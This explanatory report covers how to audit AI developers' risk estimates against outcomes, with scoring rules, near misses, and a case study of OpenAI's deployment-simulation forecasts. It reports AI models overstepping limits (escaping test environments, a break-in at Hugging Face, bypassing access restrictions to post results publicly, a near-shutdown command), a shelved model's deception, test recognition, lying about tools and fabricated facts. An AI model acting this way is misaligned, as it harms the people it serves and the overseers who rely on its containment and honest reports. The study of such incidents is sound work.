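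Adjudicators with the same data can still disagree if they use different definitions. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, software used in American criminal justice to predict whether people will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called it discriminatory because it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups.

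A case can also be left out of the record because of how the company classifies it. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident but the wiki incident as a research finding, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the wiki incident for weeks before the public did. The company said there was no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, but The Next Web countered that OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The adjudicators should therefore receive every suspected case, including those the company considers research.

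### Harms with several causes

Many harms involving a model also have other causes. A fair rule is to count a harm if the model made it materially more likely or more severe than it would have been with the tools people already had. Suppose a fraudster uses a model to write thousands of personalized emails and cheats 40 people. If the adjudicators think he would have cheated about ten by writing the emails himself, the model contributed to about 30 of the losses. If he only used it to correct his spelling, they might record the case without counting it. Because these judgments are uncertain, the auditor should publish two totals, one for all harms involving the model and one for those that meet the rule.

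Another company's mistake shouldn't automatically excuse the developer. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes how a Meta model under development reached the internet and hacked an outside system because an independent testing company had set up the test wrongly. The mistake and the model's behaviour both contributed. If Meta had estimated the overall risk of the test, its estimate should have allowed for contractors' mistakes, so the incident should count when the estimate is scored. If the estimate had applied only to a correctly isolated test, the auditor would record that this assumption failed and leave the estimate unscored.

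### Safeguards added after release

Developers often respond to early problems by adding safeguards, which change the risk they originally estimated. For example, a developer might predict 12 incidents in 180 days, or four every 60 days. Eight occur in the first 60 days, so the developer adds a filter, and four more occur in the remaining 120 days. The total matches the prediction, even though incidents occurred at twice the predicted rate before the filter was added.

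The auditor should therefore split the window at the date of the change and score the original estimate mainly on the first part. The full window is the right test if the developers assumed in their estimate that they would fix problems as they arose, and the file shows they made that assumption before release.

During limited internal use, the long-running model that OpenAI described in July misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. In one case, it was told to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it got around restrictions on outside access and posted them publicly. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and restored limited access, and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. Those weeks are evidence about the model with its new safeguards, so anyone judging the original estimate has to use the earlier period, when the model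 misbehaved. Starting with limited, monitored access may still have been a good decision, because it allowed staff to catch the problem.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, because a safeguard worked or people were lucky. Near misses are especially useful when serious incidents are too rare to provide much evidence about whether an estimate was accurate.

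Suppose a developer's past records contain 60 near misses and three serious incidents of one type, or 20 near misses per incident. After a new release, there are 30 near misses and no incidents. At the old ratio, the auditor would have expected 1.5 incidents, with about a 78% chance of at least one. A 2% estimate of that chance would look much too low even though nothing serious happened. The ratio is uncertain because it rests on only three incidents, and better safeguards would change it, but the near misses are still a good reason to look at the estimate again.

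Auditors should distinguish near misses that a safeguard stopped from those that did no harm only by luck. During the replay of past tasks, the OpenAI model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI classed this as low-severity, which may be right for that machine, but a timeout isn't a safeguard. The record should include both how severe the incident was and how severe it would have been if the command had worked. If a monitor had blocked the command, the case would also have been evidence that the monitor worked.

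Near-miss counts have the same detection problem as incident counts. A company that encourages staff to report everything may have ten times as many near misses on file as a careless one, so comparing companies by these counts would be a mistake.

### Use inside the company

Some of the most serious cases of 2026 happened before any public release. OpenAI's models left their test environments at least three times in three weeks, including the break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had deliberately lowered the safeguards to test the models' full hacking ability, and that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

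These cases bear directly on the decision to run the tests, which rested on a belief that the test environment would contain the models. They can't show how often a publicly released model would behave the same way, because such a model would have stronger safeguards. An auditor should give the decision to run the tests its own row in the list, with its own estimate and outcome. According to Fried and Sabin, many security experts think basic controls could have prevented a lot of these incidents. If so, the company may have misjudged its own security more than it misjudged the models.

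Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that both had played a part, and that models' abilities had grown faster than the company expected. That comes close to admitting a forecasting error, but he said it after the incidents. An auditor would want to find what OpenAI had written before the incidents about the abilities it expected the models to have.

Evidence about internal use is harder to get because there are no customers to report problems and few outsiders to notice them. Public documents cover some of it; for example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment. However, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

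Reports from employees are therefore important. Under a process OpenAI announced in September, any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases take longer. Employees who favor disclosure can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled. This is an improvement, but the company still decides what to publish, so the auditor should see every flag, including those that reviewers dismissed.

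### Models that were never released

The auditor should record the outcome of a withheld model as "unobserved", since neither the decision to withhold it nor the absence of harm afterwards shows whether it was dangerous.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described the decision as a delay. An auditor would need the approval record to know whether OpenAI had shelved the model or delayed it, since a delayed model may eventually be released and have an outcome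 to check.

The best available substitute for the missing outcome is probably the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that GPT-6.1 did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised task and one about reporting what it had done. Suppose usage logs show that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its instructions in ten of every million sessions, and that GPT-6.1 did so 1.5 times as often as GPT-6 Astra in tests. A rough guess for GPT-6.1 in public use would then be 15 per million sessions.

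That guess assumes that the ratio in tests would hold in real use, which it may not. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use. The comparison is still of some use to the auditor.

Later Astra models are a weaker substitute because OpenAI has a strong reason to train them not to repeat the faults that stopped GPT-6.1's release. GPT-6.1 might still have behaved badly even if a later model behaves well, but finding the same faults in a later model despite the extra training would give OpenAI's decision some support. Other companies' models are even less useful because they are trained differently and may have quite different faults.

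Anthropic's pause in the general release of new advanced models, reported on 30 November 2026, applies to a category of models, so the auditor first has to establish which models Anthropic would have released, and when. Staged access can then help confirm whether a model has a dangerous ability. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks believed to be highly secure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Staged access provides much less evidence about misuse, because Anthropic chose the partners and a general release would also reach criminals.

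Other companies' models provide better evidence about the misuse risk here than they did for GPT-6.1. If a rival releases a model with similar hacking abilities and criminals soon use it in a series of break-ins, Anthropic's caution will look justified. Six months without reported break-ins would count somewhat against the pause, unless the rival had better filters or nobody was looking for break-ins. The rival's release also changes what the auditor is trying to estimate, because Anthropic's model would add less danger once criminals could get the same help elsewhere.

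Even with these substitutes, the audit as a whole is biased. A developer that estimates a 2% risk for a dangerous model will release it and may then find out that the estimate was too low. If the developer estimates a 20% risk for a safe model and withholds it, probably no one will ever discover the error. Auditors will therefore find more cases of too little caution than of too much, even if developers make both mistakes equally often.

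## Scoring the estimates against the outcomes

Suppose that before each of its last twenty releases, a developer's staff estimated a 5% chance of a serious failure within 90 days. The adjudicators find that four of the twenty releases had one. The auditor needs a way to tell whether the estimates were too low or the developer was unlucky.

Weather forecasters have long scored their estimates against outcomes, and they use different scores for different questions. Wilson's *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts* describes the Brier score for accuracy, a skill score for improvement over a simple reference forecast, and a comparison of stated and observed frequencies for calibration. An audit of AI releases needs a couple more measures. In the formulas below, the outcome is 1 if a release had a serious failure and 0 if it didn't.

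| Measure | Formula | When it fits | The twenty releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed over expected | Failures ÷ sum of the estimates | Checking whether estimates were too low overall | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 |
| Calibration by group | The same ratio within each band of estimates | Staff gave different releases different estimates | Only one band |
| Brier score | Average of (estimate − outcome)² | Comparing two sets of estimates for the same releases | 0.1825 |
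| Log score | Average of −ln(probability given to what happened) | Very small probabilities | 0.640 |
| Predicted-to-observed ratio | Predicted rate ÷ observed rate | Behaviour common enough to count in conversations | Not applicable |

### Counting failures

The expected number of failures is the sum of the estimates, here 20 × 0.05, or one. Four occurred, so the ratio of observed to expected is 4.

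To see whether luck could explain this, assume that the estimates were right and that each release failed or didn't independently of the others. The chance of exactly *k* failures is then the number of ways to choose *k* releases from twenty, times 0.05 to the power *k*, times 0.95 to the power 20 − *k*. That comes to 35.8% for no failures, 37.7% for one, 18.9% for two and 6.0% for three. Only 1.6% remains for four or more, so bad luck is a poor explanation. (The 1.6% is the chance of this result if the estimates were right, which is different from the chance that they were right.)

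It is much harder to say how far off the estimates were. The 95% confidence interval for four failures in twenty runs from 5.7% to 43.7%, so the developer may have underestimated the risk by a little or almost ninefold. The estimates can also turn out too low without anyone having wanted a low number, if the company releases only the models with low estimates.

An overall ratio can also hide a lot. If the staff had given ten of the releases a 1% risk and the other ten 9%, they would still have expected one failure in total. Here are two ways the four failures could have fallen:

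| | Failures at 1% | Failures at 9% | Observed over expected | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff could tell which releases were riskier | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 | 0.168 |
| Staff had it backwards | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 | 0.200 |

In the top row, the staff only need to raise their estimates. In the bottom row, they expected 0.1 failures among the supposedly safe releases but there were four, so something is wrong with how they judge risk.

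In an early comparison of this kind, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau sorted 85 rain forecasts into five probability bands (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950). Rain was more common in the higher bands, but when forecasters gave it a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Forecasters with this record can tell when rain is more likely, but they need to adjust the probabilities they state. With twenty releases, an auditor can use two or three bands at most, and should fix their boundaries before seeing the outcomes.

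### Comparing with a base rate

Each model release is a one-off event, so a probability for it can't be judged right or wrong on its own, but a collection of such probabilities can be scored. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes forecasting tournaments in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for more than 500 political events. The best forecasters stayed accurate year after year, which would be very unlikely if scores mostly reflected luck. Their probabilities became less accurate when rounded to a few broad categories, so a developer that records only "low", "medium" or "high" is probably losing information.

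Each of the four releases that failed contributes (0.05 − 1)², or 0.9025, to the Brier score, and each of the sixteen that didn't contributes (0.05 − 0)², or 0.0025. The average over all twenty is 0.1825. This score means little until the auditor compares it with the score for another set of estimates.

Someone who had given every release a 20% risk would have scored 0.16. No other constant estimate would have scored better, because, as Brier showed, the best constant is always the frequency that actually occurs. Nobody knew that frequency beforehand, so the fair standard is the base rate the staff could have looked up. If two of the developer's previous twenty releases had failed, a constant estimate of 10% would have scored 0.17, still better than the staff's 0.1825.

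Forecasters often report this comparison as a skill score: 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score). A score of 0 matches the reference, and 1 is perfect. The staff get 1 − (0.1825 ÷ 0.17), or about −0.07. The skill score is fine for presenting results, but Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that forecasters can sometimes improve their expected skill score by stating probabilities they don't believe. For the Brier version, this advantage becomes negligible with many forecasts, but this comparison has only twenty.

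They also warn against comparing scores across different sets of events. If only one of the twenty releases had failed, the same 5% estimates would have scored 0.0475. A company with safe products can therefore get a better Brier score than a company with dangerous ones even if its staff are worse at estimating risk. The auditor should also check which scale was used, because Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score. Mellers and colleagues give that formula but report scores half as large as it produces.

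### Why an honest estimate gets the best score

A scoring rule is *proper* if people can't expect a better score by stating something other than what they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other statement makes their expected score worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose an engineer believes the risk is *p* and writes down *r*. Her expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

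The second term depends only on her belief. The first is zero if she writes down what she believes and positive otherwise. An engineer who believes 20% expects a score of 0.16 if she writes 20% and 0.1825 if she writes 5%. These match the earlier scores because events happened exactly as often as she believed they would.

Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test, including scoring people by the plain distance between the estimate and the outcome. The engineer who believes the risk is 20% would expect a penalty of 0.32 if she wrote 20%, but only 0.20 if she wrote zero, so the auditor would be training her to deny risks. Brier wrote that under the squared version, a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

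A proper scoring rule encourages honest estimates only if the forecaster cares about nothing but her score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony indoors if rain is likely, and a weather forecaster who has a reason to overstate the chance of rain because a relative owns the banquet hall. Similarly, if an AI company's limit for release is a 5% risk, an engineer who believes the risk is 6% and wants the launch can report 4%. This worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.02², or 0.0004, which is negligible compared with a launch bonus. Boutilier proposes adding payments that cancel the expert's interest in the decision, but this requires knowing fairly well how large that interest is.

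*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out that a standard proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honest estimates when a decision-maker picks one action and sees only its result. An engineer who believes the risk is 4% but fears being blamed could write 6%. The company would then withhold the model, and nobody could score her estimate. So the rule can reward exaggerated caution as well as false confidence.

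### Very small probabilities and frequent behaviours

For risks well under 1%, the log score is a better choice than the Brier score, which barely changes with errors among small probabilities. If the true risk is 1% and the staff estimate 0.1%, their expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than it would be with an accurate estimate, while their expected log score is 25% worse. The log score is also strictly proper, and it heavily penalises a forecaster when something happens that she called nearly impossible. The penalty is infinite if she gave it a probability of zero, so an auditor should require estimates above zero.

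Some misbehaviour is common enough to count within a single release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then checked the forecasts against real conversations. They report each error as the larger of the predicted and observed rates divided by the smaller, so 2 means the forecast was either double or half the observed rate. The largest error for one model was 21-fold.

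Suppose the staff predicted that one of the twenty models would deceive users in 10 of every 100,000 conversations. The auditor samples 200,000 conversations and finds 60 cases, or 30 per 100,000, so the estimate was too low by a factor of three. If the auditor had found none, the ratio of the predicted rate to the observed rate would be infinite, so Williams and colleagues replace each rate with (*K* + ½) ÷ (*N* + 1), where *K* is the number of cases and *N* the number of conversations. With no cases in 200,000 conversations, the observed rate becomes about 0.25 per 100,000.

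The ratio does not reflect how much data there is. Three observed cases against one predicted is a factor of three, and so is 300 against 100, but only the second is strong evidence of a bad estimate. Williams and colleagues therefore used a version of the log score for their formal tests. They compared their forecasts with the simple assumption that each misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model.

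The auditor should also record whether each estimate was too high or too low. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, that an unbiased method should underestimate half the time. Their preferred method did so 34% of the time and a simpler one 72%. A developer that underestimated 15 of 20 behaviours would be hard to excuse, since unbiased estimates with independent errors would be too low for 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

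### What twenty releases can't settle

Even if none of the twenty releases had failed, the true failure rate could have been as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, nearly three times the staff's estimate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in twenty releases is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5% when *p* = 13.9%.

Surgeons have the same problem when they report an operation that has had no complications so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a quick rule for more than 30 cases, which is to divide 3 by the number of cases to get the upper limit on the complication rate. By that rule, a developer would need about 3,000 releases without a failure to support a claim that at most one in a thousand fails.

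*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to relying on such upper limits, because people usually know something before the data come in. It recommends stating that knowledge as a starting probability and updating it with the data. An auditor who tries to start from no knowledge must still choose how to express ignorance, and the choice affects the estimate. After twenty releases without a failure, two standard choices give a 4.5% and a 2.4% chance that the twenty-first will fail.

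Stating prior knowledge is sensible, but it doesn't make twenty clean releases strong evidence for the one-in-a-thousand claim. If a developer starts out as confident in that figure as if it had already watched a thousand releases and seen one failure, twenty clean releases move its estimate only from 0.100% to 0.098%, so nearly all its confidence was there before the first release. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion about aircraft and railway software. By their calculation, someone with no prior knowledge who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should expect only an even chance of another 1,000 hours without failure.

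With a small sample, an auditor will also often miss estimates that are badly wrong. If the staff estimated a 5% risk and the auditor raises an alarm at four or more failures in twenty releases, the alarm will go off only 13% of the time when the true risk is 10%, and 59% of the time when it is 20%. The auditor would need more than 150 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true risk twice the estimate.

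All these calculations treat releases as independent, which is probably the audit's weakest assumption. Successive models often share training data, safeguards and staff, so a gap in a filter, like the one Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months, can affect several releases at once.

In an extreme case, the twenty releases might be five families of four models, where each family has a 5% chance of a flaw that makes all four fail. The expected number of failures is still one, but the chance of four or more is now 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, instead of 1.6%, so that result would be fairly ordinary. The auditor could also conclude less from a clean record, since five independent trials without a failure are consistent with a true rate of up to 45%. Real releases fall somewhere between this case and full independence, so the auditor should publish both figures and say which failures had a common cause.

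Even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, according to Littlewood and Strigini, because some inputs are hard for everyone. They also point out that nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Nobody has one for AI models either, so it is difficult to say how much one model's record should count when judging the next.

### Scoring risks that nobody can wait to observe

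A developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a thousand should have reasons, and some of those can be checked, even though no one can check the estimate itself by waiting for catastrophes. The staff might have reached the estimate for each of the twenty releases by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the step before. They thought half of the models would turn out to have a dangerous capability, someone would seriously try to misuse half of those, the safeguards would fail in a fifth of those cases, and 2% of those failures would become catastrophes. The first three probabilities give the 5% risk of a serious failure, and including the fourth gives one in a thousand.

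| Claim | Estimate | Observed | Chance of at least this many if the estimate was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | 50% | 16 of 20 | 0.6% |
| Someone attempts serious misuse | 50% | 8 of 16 | 60% |
| The safeguards fail | 20% | 4 of 8 | 5.6% |
| The failure becomes a catastrophe | 2% | 0 of 4 | Not informative |

The developer can learn more from the table than from the overall count. Its staff were roughly right about attackers, badly underestimated what the models could do, and were probably too confident in the safeguards. If the 2% is right, replacing the first three estimates with the observed frequencies raises the estimated risk of catastrophe from one in 1,000 to one in 250.

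Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use the same arithmetic to measure rare model behaviour in tests in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their program sends a model a batch of prompts, keeps those that produced the worst responses, generates similar prompts and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and after two rounds 30% of the responses are bad enough to count, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. This saves a lot of testing, but Eshra and colleagues measured runaway length and repetition under artificial prompts, and they say the results aren't estimates of how often real users would see the behaviour.

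Ordinary testing has trouble detecting failures this rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that taking one or a few responses to each prompt can give a false sense of security. Williams and colleagues concede that their method is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations if they simulate only one million. The chance of seeing at least one case would be about 10%.

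**Capability claims** are the easiest to score because developers already test for capabilities. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time, though three forecasts about one company prove little. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category. An auditor should therefore record a fixed definition of each capability along with the estimate.

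**Pooling companies** adds data faster than waiting. Five companies with twenty releases each have 100 in total, and if none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 3% instead of 14%. With an alarm at ten failures, the auditor would detect a doubling from 5% to 10% about 55% of the time, up from 13%. The companies would first have to agree on what counts as a serious failure. Pooling can also hide one company's poor record. If four companies have one failure each and the fifth has four, the total of eight is not unusual when five are expected. And if all five use similar training methods and face the same attackers, their 100 releases provide less information than 100 independent ones.

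Near misses can be scored in the same way as failures. If the staff predicted 20 in total and 30 occurred, the chance of at least that many under a correct estimate is about 2%, again assuming independence. The same 50% error in the number of serious failures, 1.5 where they expected one, would be undetectable.

Forecasts of smaller disasters can also be scored, but only slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, and a 25% chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all, which implies roughly 16% by 2031. The experts also put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Reaching 2030 without such a catastrophe would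 provide little evidence about the accuracy of either estimate.

The last step in the chain, the 2%, remains a judgment, but an auditor can at least check how good the people making it are at similar judgments. Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts on questions from their field with known answers, then gives the better experts more weight on questions whose answers are unknown. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, reviewed 49 studies that used it. Only 133 of 516 experts passed a basic test of statistical accuracy. On questions held back for checking, weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. However, the held-back questions also had known answers, and the performance-weighted estimates won because they were more precise, although they were slightly less well calibrated.

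### Whether the proxies predict the catastrophe

A sceptic could accept every number in the table and still argue that it is irrelevant to catastrophe. None of the four serious failures led to a catastrophe, but that is compatible with any probability up to about 53% for the last step, from serious failure to catastrophe. At 53%, the overall risk would be around one in ten.

Catastrophes may also have different causes from everyday failures. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers find and fix the most frequent faults first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A developer could become excellent at predicting common failures while learning nothing about these rare faults. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to do serious damage would be an even worse case, since every earlier step would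 look fine.

Epoch AI's survey gives the sceptic some support, because respondents predicted what models could do more accurately than they predicted the consequences. Their median forecasts for several AI benchmarks were close, for example 40% against an actual 40.7% on a set of very hard mathematics problems. But they expected leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

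Jones and colleagues found that common behaviour can predict rare behaviour of the same kind. They measured how likely each prompt in a small sample was to produce a harmful response, fitted a line to the ten most dangerous prompts, and extended it to forecast the worst prompts in a larger sample. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is impressive, but a tenfold error is large for a release decision. The method also assumes that later prompts are of the same kind as the earlier ones, and it predicts what a model will say rather than what people will do with it.

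So the objection applies to good results but mostly not to bad ones. A developer whose first three estimates all proved accurate would still have only an argument for its 2%. But the developer in the table based its one-in-a-thousand figure partly on an estimate that its safeguards would fail a fifth of the time. They failed half the time, so the absence of a catastrophe isn't enough reason to keep that figure.

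## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour checked after release

In March 2026 OpenAI forecast how often its new model GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in each of 20 ways, and in April its researchers checked the forecasts against real use (Williams et al.). Eleven of the behaviours involve producing content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment and extremism. Eight are kinds of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing the result of a web search. The last is saying in its private reasoning that it is being tested. Many of the forecasts were close, but a much simpler method did about as well overall.

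### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Most safety tests use prompts that someone wrote or picked because they were difficult. They show what a model does under pressure, but not how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. OpenAI's alternative, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Staff take a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, here GPT-5.2 Thinking, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
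2. The new model writes its own reply to that message, in place of the old model's.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and staff add any they find to the list.
4. Staff freeze the grading instructions for each behaviour, and a third model, GPT-5 Thinking, then uses them to grade every new reply. If it marks 20 replies in 100,000 as harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
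5. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

Using real conversations also makes the test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, and it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests. This is a substantial advantage because the forecast will be too low if a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

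The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers removed identifying details and used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use of the models through other companies' software. Someone planning a crime might well prefer a temporary chat, so the measured rates may not reflect the behaviour of the most worrying users.

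Williams and colleagues also tested the method retrospectively on the three earlier releases. Those tests deserve less weight because the researchers ran them after the outcomes existed. The tests produced rate forecasts only for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, since GPT-5 was the starting point.

### What OpenAI registered, and when

On 6 March the researchers filed their forecasts, scoring rule and statistical tests with a public registry. They predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than either assuming each behaviour would be as common as it had been with GPT-5.2 or using OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests. Those tests draw on conversations where earlier models had misbehaved, and OpenAI uses them for system cards and launch decisions. The researchers also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies.

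The observation window ran from 7 to 21 days after release, or 12 to 26 March. (These dates imply a release on 5 March, although the paper says the registration came first. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the window hadn't opened yet.)

The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the measured outcomes. However, the public had been using GPT-5.4 for six weeks by then, so staff could have heard about its faults in other ways.

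After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their inputs. One had made the difficult-prompt estimates look worse than they were. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table shows how the comparisons changed. Each *p* is the chance of a result at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed, if the simulation were no better than the alternative.

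| Forecasts | Beat GPT-5.2's rates | Beat difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed 6 March | 11 of 20 behaviours (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Filed 20 April | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The March forecasts, the only ones filed before the window opened, weren't significantly better than either alternative. The most impressive result, 0.006, depended partly on a mistake. Both mistakes had favoured OpenAI's method, and Williams and colleagues deserve credit for disclosing them and publishing all three sets of results. They say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation. OpenAI's June announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered and doesn't mention the April revision.

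### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI gives the median error across its forecasts as 1.5 times, in either direction. It adds that the worst errors can be "roughly 10x larger". Here are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
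| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the method's best result. The behaviour became three times as common, and the simulation's estimate was within 5% of the new rate.

Across all 20 behaviours, though, copying GPT-5.2's rates would also have given a median error of about 1.5. On the log score that OpenAI had registered, copying did slightly better than the simulation. That result depended largely on three behaviours. The simulation did much worse than copying on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. The differences on the other 17 nearly cancelled out.

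OpenAI emphasises the behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, because large changes matter most to a launch decision. The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than GPT-5.2's rates for 8 of those 11 behaviours, but for only 3 of the other 9. Focusing on the 11 favours the simulation, because nobody knows before release which behaviours will change, and using GPT-5.2's rates as a forecast assumes that none will. That forecast is bound to be wrong by at least 1.5 times for every behaviour in the group.

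The simulation looks better when compared with the difficult prompts. Both methods could have predicted 13 large changes in forbidden content across three successive releases. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, and the difficult prompts for 7. Three of the six changes that the difficult prompts got wrong concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so they couldn't have shown a change in either direction.

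OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) makes clear that the difficult prompts were not meant to measure rates. Williams and colleagues estimated rates from them by fitting a line, for each behaviour, to the test scores and actual rates of three earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed every test on non-violent crime, which gave an estimate of 0.7 cases per 100,000. The simulation had predicted 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

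The simulation was less useful for judging whether forbidden content would increase overall. The combined simulated rate for the nine kinds that both methods covered fell by 6% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, while the actual rate rose by 22%. Sexual content and harassment make up most of the total, and the simulation got the direction of change wrong for both.

Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low, seven were too high and one matched. That split could easily be due to chance. However, all five forecasts that were wrong by more than a factor of two were too low, which is the more dangerous error when deciding whether to release a model.

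### Where the errors came from

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do a sum and behaves as if it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have revealed it before release. But their forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. A simulation can evidently reveal a problem but give a very poor estimate of how common it will be.

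A forecast can go wrong because the simulation isn't realistic or because people use the new model differently. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on real conversations between people and GPT-5.4. Any remaining gap between simulated and actual rates had to come mainly from the simulation. To isolate the effect of changes in use, they compared those simulated rates with the ones based on GPT-5.2's conversations.

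Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed too much from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this.

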